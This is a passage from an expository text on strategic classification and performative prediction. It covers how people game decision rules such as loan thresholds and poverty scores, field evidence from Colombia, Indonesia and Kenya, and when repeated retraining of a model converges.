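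All these responses came from a computer simulation that used much the same model of behaviour as in training. The experiments therefore show that the optimisation works if that model is right, but they do not test how well it describes real spammers or firms.

### When the assumed costs are wrong

A threshold of 70 is right only if raising a score by one point costs 1. If it costs 2, the bank refuses five good applicants. If it costs 0.5, the bank makes ten bad loans, as many as with the original threshold of 60.

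Hardt and colleagues tested their algorithm on the Apontador data, deliberately giving it the wrong costs. It beat a standard classifier even when spammers gamed only a little and the assumed cost of changing each feature was noticeably wrong. Levanon and Rosenfeld got less encouraging results on the same data. The algorithm reached about 69% when true costs were almost separable, but dropped quickly to 50% as they became less so.

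In two simulations, misjudging how much a change costs seemed to do less harm than misjudging which changes are possible. In one with three features, Björkegren and colleagues assumed costs twice as high as the real ones and ignored how the features interacted. The squared error rose from 1.9 to 10.8, still far below the 3,961 for ordinary least squares. Levanon and Rosenfeld simulated subjects who could change their features only along a curve. Training that assumed they could move freely got 52% right, compared with 89% for training that ignored gaming and 98% for training that first learned the curve from data.

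A decision-maker who is unsure what it costs people to change their data can train against the worst case within a plausible range of costs. In one of Levanon and Rosenfeld's tests, changes actually cost a quarter of what the decision-maker had estimated. Training on the estimate gave 74% accuracy, training for the worst case in a range around it gave 91%, and training on the true cost would have given nearly 100%.

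### When some subjects don't respond

Even if a designer estimates the costs of manipulation correctly, the assumption about how people respond to them may be wrong. Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021), in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, point out that if everyone responded optimally, people would cluster exactly at the threshold, with nobody just below it. They found no such pattern in American credit scores from 2003, when many lenders used a cut-off of 620. Scores on New York's high school exit exams did cluster just above the pass mark, but this was because teachers adjusted the marks while grading. The cluster disappeared after the state reformed grading.

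If only a share q of the bank's applicants respond, a threshold t between 60 and 70 produces on average

(1 − q)(t − 60) + q(70 − t)

errors. The first term counts good applicants who don't respond and miss out, and the second counts bad ones who game their way in. A threshold of 70 is best if more than half of the applicants respond, and 60 is best if fewer than half do. If exactly half respond, every threshold in between gives five errors. The bank therefore needs to know how many people respond as well as how far they can move.

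Jagadeesan and colleagues prove a more general version of this point. They consider every model in which subjects spend less on gaming than acceptance is worth and are never worse off when the threshold is lower. Under mild conditions, assuming that subjects best-respond perfectly leads to the strictest threshold of any of these models, and so places the heaviest burden on good subjects.

A few unresponsive subjects can prevent the rule from ever settling. Suppose the bank has ten applicants at each score, one of whom never responds, and that it eventually learns who would have repaid, including those it refused. At a threshold of 70, only ten applicants remain between 60 and 69, all good ones who didn't respond. Based on these data, lowering the threshold to 60 would appear to admit them without admitting any bad applicants. But once the bank lowers it, 90 bad applicants move up to 60. Refitting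 the rule then raises the threshold one point at a time to 65, where good applicants again outnumber bad ones at the threshold, and the next refit drops it back to 60. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that for a single score with a threshold, no stable rule exists if any fraction of subjects, however small, never responds and the rest respond perfectly.

An alternative model called noisy response assumes that each person aims at a slightly wrong version of the threshold. Some overshoot and change more than they need to, while others fall short and waste their effort. This spreads out the cluster of people at the threshold, and stable rules exist again, at least in the sense that small adjustments would not improve them. The best threshold is also lower than under perfect response, and in simulations it falls further as the noise grows. A decision-maker could estimate the noise by asking a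 sample of people where they think the threshold is, without trying out a bad rule on anyone.

### Why a more flexible model may not help

When a model is inaccurate, engineers often turn to a more flexible one. Neural networks and several other kinds of model are universal approximators, meaning that with enough parameters they can approximate any boundary between acceptance and rejection as closely as desired. In *Strategic Classification with Non-Linear Classifiers*, Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld (2025) prove that these models lose this property once the people they judge respond strategically to them.

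The important boundary is the effective one, which separates the original features of people who end up accepted from those of people who don't. With a linear rule and a cost proportional to straight-line distance, everyone who moves goes in the same direction. The effective boundary is then the published one shifted by the distance people are willing to move, and the decision-maker can shift it back. With a curved boundary, people move in different directions. Sharp corners around the accepted region become rounded, and some parts of the published boundary stop having any effect.

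Some effective boundaries are therefore impossible. Suppose the bank wanted to offer a special loan only to applicants who score from 60 to 65, and applicants could raise or lower their scores by up to 10 points. Even if the bank accepted only a score of 62, everyone from 52 to 72 could get in, so no rule can limit the loan to a narrower group.

Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld construct populations in which every good subject has bad subjects close by on all sides. A flexible model could separate the two groups perfectly if nobody responded to it, but once subjects respond, no rule does better than giving everybody the more common answer. Real data are unlikely to be arranged this way. In experiments with two overlapping groups, the highest achievable accuracy fell as the overlap grew and as subjects could move further, but the best flexible rule still beat the best linear one. A flexible model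 may therefore be worth using, but more parameters are unlikely to remove every error.

### Randomised rules

Unlike the rules so far, a randomised rule gives each set of features a probability of acceptance rather than a definite answer. The bank could refuse everyone at 54 or below, accept everyone at 66 or above, and raise the probability by one-twelfth for each point in between. An extra point is then worth at most 10/12 to an applicant and costs 1, so nobody games the rule. The randomness causes three errors on average, because some applicants near 60 get the wrong result.

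That is worse than a threshold of 70 if everyone responds. But nobody games the lottery, so it gives three errors regardless of how many applicants would have responded to a fixed threshold. If half of them would, the best fixed threshold gives five. Geary and Gouk (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, prove that the best randomised rule is never less accurate than the best deterministic one, because a deterministic rule is a randomised one with probabilities of 0 and 1. They also prove that it is sometimes more accurate, and that learning a randomised rule from data takes at most a similar number of examples. Braverman and Garg (2020), in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, likewise find that randomness can improve accuracy when there is a single feature.

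The bank's lottery works only if applicants respond before they know the result of the draw. If the bank drew a threshold at random and announced it, applicants would game that threshold as usual. However, as Hutton and colleagues explain, Ahmadi and colleagues showed in 2023 that announcing the draw is better for a decision-maker who faces a long series of subjects and learns from each one. If the draw is secret, the gap between the decision-maker's errors and those of the best fixed rule may grow in proportion to the number of subjects, whereas announcing it can shrink the average gap per subject towards zero. Hutton and colleagues prove that when a perfect rule exists, randomisation can reduce mistakes early in the series, but after enough subjects it can't beat the lower limit on mistakes that applies to deterministic learning.

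Björkegren and colleagues rejected randomisation because it undermines a main purpose of transparency, which is that people should know how they are judged. A bank that used randomisation would also have to explain to two applicants with identical records why only one got a loan.

### Declining to decide

A rule can also abstain and pass a case to a human reviewer. In *When In Doubt, Abstain*, Alkarmi, Huang and Liu (2025) prove that a decision-maker who uses this option optimally is never worse off for having it, because they can always choose never to abstain.

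Abstaining can also discourage gaming. Suppose the bank keeps its original threshold of 60 but sends every score from 51 to 69 to a reviewer. Applicants now need 70 for an automatic loan. Those with scores from 60 to 69 pay to reach it, while those from 51 to 59 can't afford to and go to review. If applicants gain nothing from a review, as Alkarmi and colleagues assume, the bank makes no bad loans but pays for nine reviews.

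A plain threshold of 70 would have given the same result without the reviews. Alkarmi and colleagues hold the original classifier fixed, so abstention in their model partly makes up for a threshold that the decision-maker could have moved. Abstention is more useful when the decision-maker doesn't know how people will respond. If only half of the bank's applicants respond, a threshold of 70 turns away about five good applicants whom a reviewer might find.

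## Measuring how people respond, in the field and the laboratory

To choose between a threshold of 60 and one of 70, the bank needs to know how many points applicants can realistically add and what share of them will do it. Records from before the rule contain neither number. The bank can estimate both from signs of gaming in later records, or run an experiment that pays people to change their behaviour and measures how much they do.

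### Traces in the records

When a rule has a threshold, gaming produces bunching, with too many subjects just past the threshold and too few just short of it. Suppose the bank has ten applicants at every score, and six of every ten respond. Once it publishes the threshold of 60, only four applicants remain at each score from 50 to 59, and 70 have a score of exactly 60. This gap below the threshold is ten points wide, so applicants will raise their scores by ten points but not eleven, and each point must cost them about a tenth of what the loan is worth. The share who respond is the share missing at each score in the gap, which is six in ten.

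In real data, the gap below the threshold doesn't have a sharp lower edge. If some applicants can raise their scores more easily than others, only they will move up from far below the threshold, and the gap will get shallower with distance. An analyst also has to know what the scores would have looked like without the rule. The best guide is the same score from before the rule was published. If that isn't available, the analyst can fit a smooth curve to the scores well away from the threshold and extend it across the gap, but scores can be lumpy for reasons unrelated to gaming. The analyst can check for this by looking for similar lumps at scores where the decision doesn't change.

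Bunching doesn't show who is responsible for altered scores. On New York's school exams, the teachers who did the marking changed the scores. Bunching also can't separate gaming from improvement, and a lack of bunching doesn't prove that nobody is gaming. The borrowers who did not cluster at the 620 cut-off in 2003 may have left their scores alone, or may have tried to raise them without knowing where the cut-off was or how to reach it.

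If the benefit grows with every point, people have no threshold to bunch at, so the analyst has to look for features that change without a matching change in outcomes. In the original loan example, publishing the threshold raised the average score although no more applicants could repay. The change was clearest at a score of exactly 60, where only one applicant in eleven repaid after publication. A recession would also make borrowers default more often at a given score, but it would affect the whole range of scores and wouldn't push them up. A change in who applies is harder to rule out, and one way to test for it is to compare the features that the rule rewards with similar features that it ignores.

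The bank sees repayment only from people it accepts, so it could also lend to a small random sample of applicants regardless of their scores, and treat the extra defaults as the cost of the information.

### Colombia's poverty score

Colombia provides a clear case of bunching. Local governments there interviewed households about their living conditions and used a formula to convert the answers into a poverty score from 0 to 100, known as SISBEN. Households with low scores qualified for social programmes. Camacho and Conover (2011), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, tracked the distribution of these scores over time. In the early years, they found that some local politicians timed the interviews around elections, but the distribution showed no break at the cut-off. After local officials received the formula, the distribution dropped sharply exactly at the cut-off, with many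 more households just below it than just above.

The timing makes this persuasive. Ordinary economic changes could raise or lower poverty, but they would not cluster households on one side of an administrative line in the same period that officials learned how to calculate it.

The cliff was larger where mayoral elections were more competitive, and smaller where there were more community organisations and newspapers had a wider circulation. These are correlations, but they suggest that officials did much of the gaming and had votes to gain from it. The best-response model assumes that the household changes its own features and bears the burden of doing so. In Colombia the person filling in the form could change them with almost no effort, and the main deterrent was the risk of exposure. A designer who estimated only how hard it is for a family to look poorer would have missed this, because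 what matters is how hard it is for whoever can most easily alter the record.

### Indonesia's census questions

A household that wants to look poorer can hide a television from the interviewer or go without one. The record shows no television in both cases, but it is false only if the family hid one. Hiding a television is little trouble for the family, while going without means losing the use of it. The two responses also call for different remedies, so a study needs to measure them separately.

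*The (lack of) Distortionary Effects of Proxy-Means Tests* (Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues, 2018) reports a field experiment in Indonesia. The government was surveying 25 million households to decide who should receive aid, and in randomly chosen provinces it added questions about flat-screen televisions and mobile phone SIM cards. Because the provinces were chosen at random, any later difference between those with and without the added questions could be attributed to the questions.

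Six months later, in a separate survey, households in the provinces with the extra questions reported owning fewer televisions, but the difference then faded. Television sales and actual ownership of SIM cards didn't change, so people seem to have temporarily adjusted what they told interviewers rather than what they bought.

This is reassuring for anyone who fears that asset tests make poor families avoid useful possessions, but a few months of false answers is enough to distort a census that decides who gets aid. The result may also depend on how much households knew. A family that has only heard a question about televisions doesn't know whether the answer counts or how much.

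### The Kenyan experiment

Neither study estimated how hard it was for people to change each feature, which a decision-maker needs to know to train a strategy-robust rule. In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) describe an experiment in Kenya that measured this difficulty, used the measurements to train a rule, and then tested the rule on people with a reason to game it. To their knowledge, it was the first such test under real manipulation.

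The researchers chose to run the experiment in Kenya, where gaming already mattered. Many Kenyans borrow small sums through apps that use data on their phone use to decide whether to lend, and 27% of adults had such a loan outstanding around the time of the experiment. One fraudster spent months studying how a lender approved loans, used 30 SIM cards to generate data, and then took $30,000 in a day.

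Because financial regulations kept the researchers from making real loans, they built an app that tracked how people used their phones and paid them according to what it inferred. They recruited 1,557 adults with smartphones through the Busara Center, a research organisation in Nairobi. The app recorded more than 1,000 features, such as the number of calls and texts, battery levels and which apps people used. Every Wednesday it offered each participant a new challenge, and the centre sent their earnings to their phones the following week.

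The challenges came in three kinds:

- In control weeks participants earned a fixed sum and had no reason to change anything.
- In weeks with a simple challenge they earned a random amount for one particular behaviour, such as 12 shillings for every call they received. (A Kenyan shilling was worth about one US cent.) A few challenges deducted money instead.
- In weeks with a complex challenge they could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed that they belonged to some group, such as high earners.

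The control weeks and simple challenges provided the training data. The complex challenges, which ran from November 2019 to January 2020, tested the finished rules. The app predicted fixed characteristics such as income or intelligence, which the researchers had mostly measured when people enrolled. Making more phone calls could not change those measurements, so any response to a complex challenge was gaming.

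### From rewards to costs

The estimates use the best response derived in the previous section. If changing a behaviour by Δ costs ½cΔ², a person who earns β for each unit will stop at Δ = β/c. The researchers chose β and observed Δ, so they could solve for c. For example, if a reward of 1 cent per text makes people send 29 more texts a week, c is 1/29, or about 0.034.

Björkegren and colleagues first estimated each person's natural behaviour from the control weeks. They then found the costs that best explained how far people moved from it when offered a reward. Because the rewards were random, the researchers could distinguish people who respond strongly to a reward for calling from people who make a lot of calls anyway.

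The table lists some of the results. The last column applies the formula to a person of ordinary gaming ability.

| Behaviour | Estimated cost c | Weekly change for a reward of 1 cent each |
|---|---|---|
| Text sent | 0.035 | 29 |
| Text received | 0.037 | 27 |
| Text sent or received in the evening | 0.057 | 18 |
| Call made | 0.48 | 2 |
| Call received | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Call with someone not in the contact list | 1.93 | 0.5 |
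| Different person who sends a text | 6.04 | 0.2 |
| Day of using a WhatsApp-type app | 35.4 | 0.03 |

Texts are cheap to send, so people sent more of them. Receiving a call takes someone else's cooperation and was about twice as costly as making one. Statistics that depend on a whole week's pattern were even harder to change. The estimated cost of changing the average length of a call ran into the millions, but that figure shouldn't be taken literally. The procedure raises the estimate when there is little evidence that people responded, so a very high cost means only that the researchers couldn't detect a response.

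Rewarding one behaviour sometimes changed another. People who earned money for missed incoming calls also sent more texts, perhaps to ask friends to ring them. But about 95% of these side effects were too small or too noisy to distinguish from zero, and the final model left them all out.

People also differed in how easily they could game the system. Those who described their technical skills as advanced found it about 9% easier than the rest, but observable traits like this did not explain most of the variation. Someone at the 90th percentile of this ability could change their behaviour twice as easily as someone at the 10th.

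The data gave some support to the assumptions behind the formula. Behaviour changed roughly in proportion to the reward, as quadratic costs imply, although people seemed to respond less to deductions. Behaviours that were easier to change on average also varied more from person to person, which fits a model where each person has a single gaming ability across all behaviours.

### The two rules side by side

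For each characteristic, the researchers trained one rule with LASSO, which ignores gaming, and one strategy-robust rule. They limited each rule to three features so that people could read it on a small screen. The table shows the two rules for income, in shillings.

| | Standard rule | Strategy-robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed amount | 301 | 305 |
| Each call made | +0.625 | +0.542 |
| Each text sent | −0.395 | −0.107 |
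| Each text received | +0.065 | not used |
| Each text sent or received in the evening | not used | −0.121 |

Higher earners made more calls and sent fewer texts. The strategy-robust rule keeps most of the weight on calls, which are fairly hard to change, but puts almost three-quarters less weight on texts sent. It also drops texts received in favor of evening texts, which are somewhat harder to manipulate.

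Each participant faced a randomly chosen rule, and whether they could see it was also random. Some saw only the prize and the characteristic the app was predicting. Others also saw the formula in plain language and had a calculator with sliders that showed what they would earn. No one who had seen the formula for a characteristic was later assigned that characteristic with the formula hidden.

People who didn't know the formula guessed badly. Across all the rules, 61% of the estimated changes in their behaviour went against what the rule rewarded. In the income challenge they seemed to make fewer calls and send more texts, although that difference could have been due to chance. Among people who saw the formula, 75% of the changes went in the direction it rewarded. Few of these changes were statistically significant individually, so the pattern across all of them is better evidence than the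 change in any single behaviour.

### What happened to accuracy

The researchers measured error as the typical gap, in dollars, between what a rule paid people and what it should have paid them given their true characteristics. They used the root mean squared error, which counts large mistakes more heavily. The table shows averages over eight characteristics, including income, intelligence, marital status and technical skill.

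| Situation | Standard rule | Strategy-robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Control weeks, when nobody had a reason to game | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| In use, rule kept secret | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| In use, rule disclosed | $4.64 | $4.13 |
| Disclosed, as the model had predicted | $7.78 | $4.02 |

Without manipulation, the strategy-robust rule's error was eight cents higher than that of the rule that didn't anticipate manipulation. When the rules were disclosed, its error was 51 cents (11%) lower, a gap unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.021). For income alone, the gap was 19 cents, but with fewer than a hundred observations for each rule, that could easily be due to chance.

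Disclosing the standard rule raised its error by 23%, from $3.78 to $4.64. The strategy-robust rule, when disclosed, had an error only 9.3% above the same $3.78, so it avoided 59% of that increase. These percentages measure how much worse a lender with an ordinary secret rule would do by publishing that rule, or by replacing it with a strategy-robust one and publishing that. Compared with its own secret version, the strategy-robust rule's error was about 11% higher when disclosed.

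The online appendix (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026) reports the same errors and adds a check. It leaves out participants who had earlier received a simple challenge for a behaviour that later appeared in a complex rule, since they might have learned from the practice. This hardly changed the errors of the disclosed rules, which were $4.68 for the standard rule and $4.11 for the robust one. But the error of the secret standard rule rose to $5.12, higher than when the rule was disclosed. That figure is very noisy, and gaming can hardly explain why disclosure would make the rule more accurate. Still, it makes the 23% less secure than the finding that the robust rule does better when both rules are public.

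The model predicted the error of the disclosed robust rule to within 11 cents but overstated the standard rule's error by more than $3. It ranked the rules more accurately than it predicted the size of their errors. Björkegren and colleagues conclude that the method works by avoiding weights that invite manipulation, and that it may not need exact cost estimates to do so.

Differences between people mattered a great deal. When the researchers removed the unexplained variation in gaming ability from their model, it ranked the disclosed rules about as poorly as a model in which nobody gamed. This agrees with the theory in the previous section. Measuring only the average response to an incentive misses the variation between people that makes predictions less accurate.

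### How far the result carries

The stakes were small. Payments under the disclosed rules averaged less than $4 a week and could not exceed about $10. That is close to the typical digital loan in Kenya at the time, which was under $5, but the results provide little evidence of how people would respond when seeking a mortgage or a disability benefit. With more to gain, people might find new methods, as the fraudster with 30 SIM cards did, as well as making more use of existing ones. An experiment with small rewards can't estimate the cost of methods that participants had too little reason to try.

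Participants also faced a new challenge each week, so they had little time to learn, whereas a real borrower can study the same lender for months. This would make the experiment understate gaming, particularly of secret rules.

All the rules were linear and used at most three features, and payment rose smoothly with the score, so the experiment didn't test thresholds, neural networks or the combinations of many features found in larger models. Phone use also predicted the characteristics in question poorly. It explained only about 3% of the variation in income, which makes the typical error just 1.5% smaller than that of paying everyone the average. A lender with better data would have more accuracy to lose to manipulation.

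The choice of characteristics somewhat favoured the new method. One criterion was that the standard and robust rules differ enough to compare, and Björkegren and colleagues acknowledge that this tends to select cases more sensitive to manipulation. The average gain across all the characteristics a lender might want to predict would probably be smaller.

A power cut and a fault in the app also kept some participants from uploading data, a server failure wiped out one week of data, and a coding error prevented the researchers from using age as a characteristic. After the experiment, they found that their first cost estimates were not the best fit and that most of the rules had used a slightly wrong formula for differences in gaming ability. They later calculated that the median rule they had used still achieved 90% of the improvement expected from the corrected one. Such errors would more likely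 have worsened the robust rule's performance than improved it.

### Cheaper ways to estimate costs

Few institutions can run a six-month experiment before launching a rule. The simplest substitute is to ask people what they expect. Björkegren and colleagues asked 13 experts and 158 online workers to predict how a typical Kenyan would respond to each reward. The correlation between the predicted and measured difficulty of changing each behavior was only 0.30. The respondents thought it would be about 1.4 times as hard to change the number of calls made as the number of texts sent, but the experiment showed it was about 14 times as hard.

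Even these guesses helped somewhat. In simulations using the costs measured in the experiment, a disclosed income rule trained on the guesses had an error of $3.64, compared with $3.88 for the standard rule and $3.59 for the rule trained on the measured costs. The guesses made no real difference for intelligence. A rough ranking of features by how easy they are to fake may therefore help a designer who has no data, but not reliably.

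A lender can also start from market prices, since the price of a text or a call is roughly what a customer must spend to make one more. One survey respondent pointed out that if a call costs 4 cents a minute and the reward is 2 cents a second, two friends can put their phones down and leave the line open all day. Prices leave out the time, trouble and embarrassment involved, but a lender can use them to spot a reward that exceeds the cost of faking.

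A lender already using a rule cannot observe its customers' natural behaviour, because they may already be gaming the rule. Björkegren and colleagues show how to estimate that behaviour and the costs of gaming together, provided the lender varies the rule's weights at random. This approach depends more heavily on the model being right, because the lender infers what people would have done without the rule instead of observing it.

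The method also doesn't require seeing the same person many times. To imitate a lender whose customers apply only once, the researchers kept one randomly chosen week with a reward for each participant, estimated the costs, and repeated this with other random weeks. The averages of these estimates had a correlation of 0.9987 with the estimates from the full data. But averaging removes much of the noise, and a lender would have only one such estimate.

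### When people misread the rule

Costs estimated from people's behaviour also reflect their mistakes. If applicants act as though a point costs 2 when its price is 1, the bank should plan for a cost of 2. It can do this without knowing why they act that way as long as the rule and the rewards stay similar, but it needs to know why to predict how people will respond to a different rule.

People often misjudge how much each feature counts. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024) model people who respond optimally to the wrong weights. In an invented example, a lender scores income and savings from 0 to 100, weights them 0.8 and 0.2, and accepts applicants with a weighted total of at least 60. Three applicants believe the weights are 0.6 and 0.4. The effort a change takes is the square of the straight-line distance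 between old and new features, and all three applicants can manage the change they plan.

| Income and savings | Score the applicant believes | True score | True score after responding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 50 | 50 | 60.8 |
| 30 and 80 | 50 | 40 | 50.8 |
| 70 and 20 | 50 | 60 | 70.8 |

All three think they are ten points short, so each adds 11.5 to income and 7.7 to savings. The first gets the loan but puts in about 31% more effort than necessary. The second puts in the same effort and is still refused. The third would have qualified without changing anything.

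Ebrahimi and colleagues prove that mistakes like these can hurt the lender, even though people who misread a rule are worse at gaming it. If qualified applicants fall short or give up while unqualified ones overshoot and get in, the lender would do better with applicants who gamed the rule competently.

Their user studies found this kind of error in practice. Participants had a budget for improving features, and each further change used more of the budget. They were also given an explanation of how much each feature counted. They tended to underestimate the most important feature and overestimate the least important one, and the error grew when there were more features or the weights were more unequal. When the weights were similar, some participants put too much effort into whichever feature started lowest.

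These findings qualify the Kenyan results. Participants there revealed their costs through challenges that each specified one behaviour and a price, so they had no weights to misjudge. The complex rules had three features, and people may have misread them even with a calculator. A rule with 50 features would leave more room for error, so costs measured one feature at a time could poorly predict how people would respond to it.

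### Losses, expectations and long odds

Even people who understand the rule may not weigh the benefits of gaming it against the drawbacks as the standard model assumes. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (Lv, Mao and colleagues, 2026) models gaming with prospect theory, a psychological account of how people choose under risk. In this model, people mind a loss more than they value an equal gain, judge results against what they expected, and give small probabilities too much weight.

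The first of these can make a strategy-robust rule too strict, which Lv and colleagues call over-defence. If the bank's applicants feel each unit of cost twice as strongly as a unit of benefit, they respond as though points cost twice as much, and the bank refuses five good applicants if it sets the threshold at 70.

The opposite failure, under-defence, occurs when people change their features more than a rational person would. If applicants fear refusal so much that they will spend 15 to get a loan worth 10, those who start at 55 to 59 can reach a threshold of 70, and the bank makes five bad loans.

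When people overspend like this, even the strictest threshold in Jagadeesan and colleagues' comparison, which assumes perfect best responses, can be too low. The tendency to overrate small chances may matter when the rule is secret or random, because applicants with little chance of acceptance might then try to game it anyway. It can't matter when a person knows for certain which features the rule accepts.

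Lv and colleagues train a classifier to account for all three tendencies and report that it performed well across a range of behaviour on synthetic and real data. Before using it, a bank would have to estimate how strong each tendency is among its own applicants, and a wrong estimate could still lead to over-defence or under-defence.

### When people ask a language model what to do

Many applicants can now also get advice from language models. Xie, Rauch and Zhang (2025), in *How Strategic Agents Respond*, simulated people in five settings, including hiring, lending and school admissions, who asked commercial language models how to divide their effort among features. They compared the advice with the best response that theory predicts. The results were similar over the whole population, and the advice raised people's scores even when the language model wasn't given the decision rule. The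 advice for individuals differed more from the theory, because the language models spread effort across more features than the theoretical response did.

Real applicants may not follow the advice exactly, as the simulated people did, so the study shows only what language models recommend. If real applicants did follow it, estimates of gaming ability made before such advice was common could become outdated. In Kenya, differences in that ability caused the damage. Those differences could shrink if everyone used the advice, which would make gaming easier to correct for, or grow if only some people did.

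## Retraining when the rule changes its own data

Most institutions that see a model getting worse retrain it on recent data, deploy the new version and repeat this on a schedule. This is attractive because it doesn't require estimating how hard it is for people to change a feature. But people respond to each new rule, so the data it was trained on are out of date soon after it is deployed.

Suppose the bank starts with a threshold of 60, every applicant responds to it, and the bank refits the threshold each time it learns who would have repaid. It changes the threshold only if another one would have made fewer errors on the latest data. One good applicant and ten bad ones score exactly 60. Refusing all eleven would lose one good customer and prevent ten bad loans, so the bank raises the threshold to 61. Everyone whose starting score is between 51 and 60 then pays to reach 61, and the bank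 refits again.

| Threshold in use | Good applicants at exactly that score | Bad applicants at exactly that score | Threshold after refitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 | 10 | 61 |
| 61 | 2 | 9 | 62 |
| 62 | 3 | 8 | 63 |
| 63 | 4 | 7 | 64 |
| 64 | 5 | 6 | 65 |
| 65 | 6 | 5 | 65 |

The bank makes 40 bad loans while raising its threshold to 65 and five more in every round after that. It stops at 65 because, based on its data, a threshold of 66 would turn away six good applicants to avoid five bad ones. But all six good applicants would raise their scores by the extra point, while the bad applicant who started at 55 could no longer reach the threshold. A threshold of 66 would therefore produce four errors instead of the six the bank expects. The bank has no data showing this because nobody has yet responded to a threshold of 66.

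### Stable rules and optimal rules

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues introduced the standard notation for this loop in *Performative Prediction*. The symbol θ stands for the numbers that define the rule, such as a threshold or a set of weights. The distribution map D(θ) gives the features and outcomes that the decision-maker sees after subjects respond to θ. For the bank, D(60) has eleven applicants at 60 and nobody from 50 to 59, and D(70) has eleven at 70 and nobody from 60 to 69.

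Write Risk(θ, D) for the average loss of rule θ on data D. The performative risk of a rule is its loss on the data that it produces itself:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ)).

A stable rule θₛ minimises Risk(θ, D(θₛ)), the risk on the data that θₛ produces, which stay fixed while θ varies. An optimal rule minimises Risk(θ, D(θ)), where the data change with θ.

Stability is easy to check. The decision-maker collects data under the current rule, refits, and sees whether another rule does better on that data. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable rules to echo chambers, since the data they produce never contradict them. To confirm that a rule is optimal, the decision-maker would also need to know how people would respond to every other rule.

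In the loan example, every threshold from 65 to 70 is stable, but only 70 is optimal. The threshold the bank settles on depends on where it starts. If it starts at 71 and learns that the refused applicant at 60 would have repaid, refitting lowers the threshold to 60, and from there it rises to 65 as before. An optimal rule can also be unstable. For instance, refitting would raise the best weight in Frankel and Kartik's example.

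### When retraining converges

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable rule if

ε < γ/β.

The three constants describe the subjects and the loss function:

- ε is the sensitivity of the data to the rule. If the rule changes by one unit, the data move by at most ε, measured by the average distance that points must travel to turn one distribution into the other.
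- β limits how much a change in the data can alter the slope of the loss, which is what training follows to find the best rule.
- γ is the least curvature of the loss. When γ is large, the loss rises steeply on either side of the best rule, so a small change in the data can't move that rule far.

The proof compares two rules that are one unit apart. The data they produce differ by at most ε, so the slopes of the loss differ by at most εβ, and the refitted rules differ by at most εβ/γ. If that ratio is below 1, each round of retraining brings the rule closer to the stable one:

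‖θₖ − θₛ‖ ≤ (εβ/γ)ᵏ ‖θ₀ − θₛ‖.

With a ratio of 0.5, seven rounds are enough to remove 99% of the initial distance. With 0.9 it can take 44 rounds, and with 0.99 it can take 459. If a lender has to wait a year each round to see who defaults, retraining is practical only when the ratio is well below 1.

For example, suppose a lender forecasts the percentage of its borrowers who will default and charges more interest when the forecast is higher, and the higher interest causes more defaults. If the forecast is θ percent, the default rate is 6 + 0.4θ percent. With squared error (halved, to keep the constants simple), β and γ are both 1, and ε is 0.4. A first forecast of 6% produces a default rate of 8.4%. If the lender uses each default rate as its next forecast, the next two rates are 9.4% and 9.7%, and the rates converge to 10%.

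If each point of forecast added 1.2 points of default instead, the same procedure would give 6%, 13.2%, 21.8% and 32.2%, and the forecasts would keep rising. A strong effect in the opposite direction makes the forecasts swing. If the default rate were 22 − 1.2θ, a forecast of 10% would be exactly right, but a lender who started at 9% would get 11.2%, then 8.6%, then 11.7%, missing by more each time. Forecasts can still settle when the effect exceeds the bound, but they are no longer guaranteed to.

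When subjects game the rule, ε depends on how easily they can do so. Based on the costs measured in the Kenyan experiment, the number of texts sent is about 30 times as sensitive to its weight as the number of calls received. A designer can lower ε by relying on features that are hard for subjects to change, or raise γ by penalising large weights, at some loss of fit to the current data.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues also simulated a lender that retrained on real credit records while applicants adjusted some of their features. Retraining converged within a few rounds when applicants responded weakly, but not when they responded strongly. They proved that a stable rule is close to an optimal one when the response is weak. The two rules are at most 2Lε/γ apart, where L is the fastest rate at which the loss can change with the data.

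The theorem doesn't cover the bank's threshold because the loss, a count of errors, jumps instead of curving, and the data also jump when a one-point change in the threshold moves a whole cluster of applicants. The bank can therefore have six stable thresholds, or none if a few applicants never respond.

Recent work relaxes these conditions. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) proves that retraining can converge despite strong feedback if the data contain even a small signal that the model doesn't disturb, provided the training is suitably normalised or regularised. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) drops all assumptions about the distribution map. In its method, the decision-maker keeps retraining and then picks among its past models at random. This mixture approaches stability with a practical amount of data, whereas the original finite-sample results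 required an amount that grew exponentially with the number of parameters. Neither result guarantees that the stable rule is a good one. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) examines how reliably a decision-maker can state the uncertainty of its predictions once the feedback loop has settled.

### How often to retrain

The theorem assumes that in each round every subject has responded and every outcome is known. In *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out that drivers may adapt to a navigation system within hours, but loan applicants may take years to learn how a new rule works. They add that a lender who can learn only from real deployments may take impractically long to find a good model, and they know of no solution.

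Refitting too early can also mislead the bank. Suppose it has ten applicants at each score and only 5% of them have found out about the threshold of 60 by the first refit. Ten good applicants and five bad ones then have a score of exactly 60, so the bank sees no reason to change anything. Once everybody has found out, there will be 100 bad applicants at 60. If the bank instead moves straight to the optimal threshold of 70, it refuses good applicants who would have been willing to raise their scores, until they learn that they need 70.

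Pooling data from several past rules can make repeated retraining more stable. Khorsandi and colleagues (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, simulated 50 rounds of retraining on credit data and averaged the results over 500 runs. In the simulation, refused applicants replaced some of their features with those of other applicants. Training on data from more of the past rounds reduced the swings in performance, but sometimes made performance worse along the way. The process ended at roughly the same stable rule however many past rounds were used.

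The decision-maker must also choose between many small updates and fewer large ones. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that updating after every new case works well when subjects respond weakly, because the data change little between updates. When subjects respond strongly, retraining converges faster if the decision-maker collects more cases before each release.

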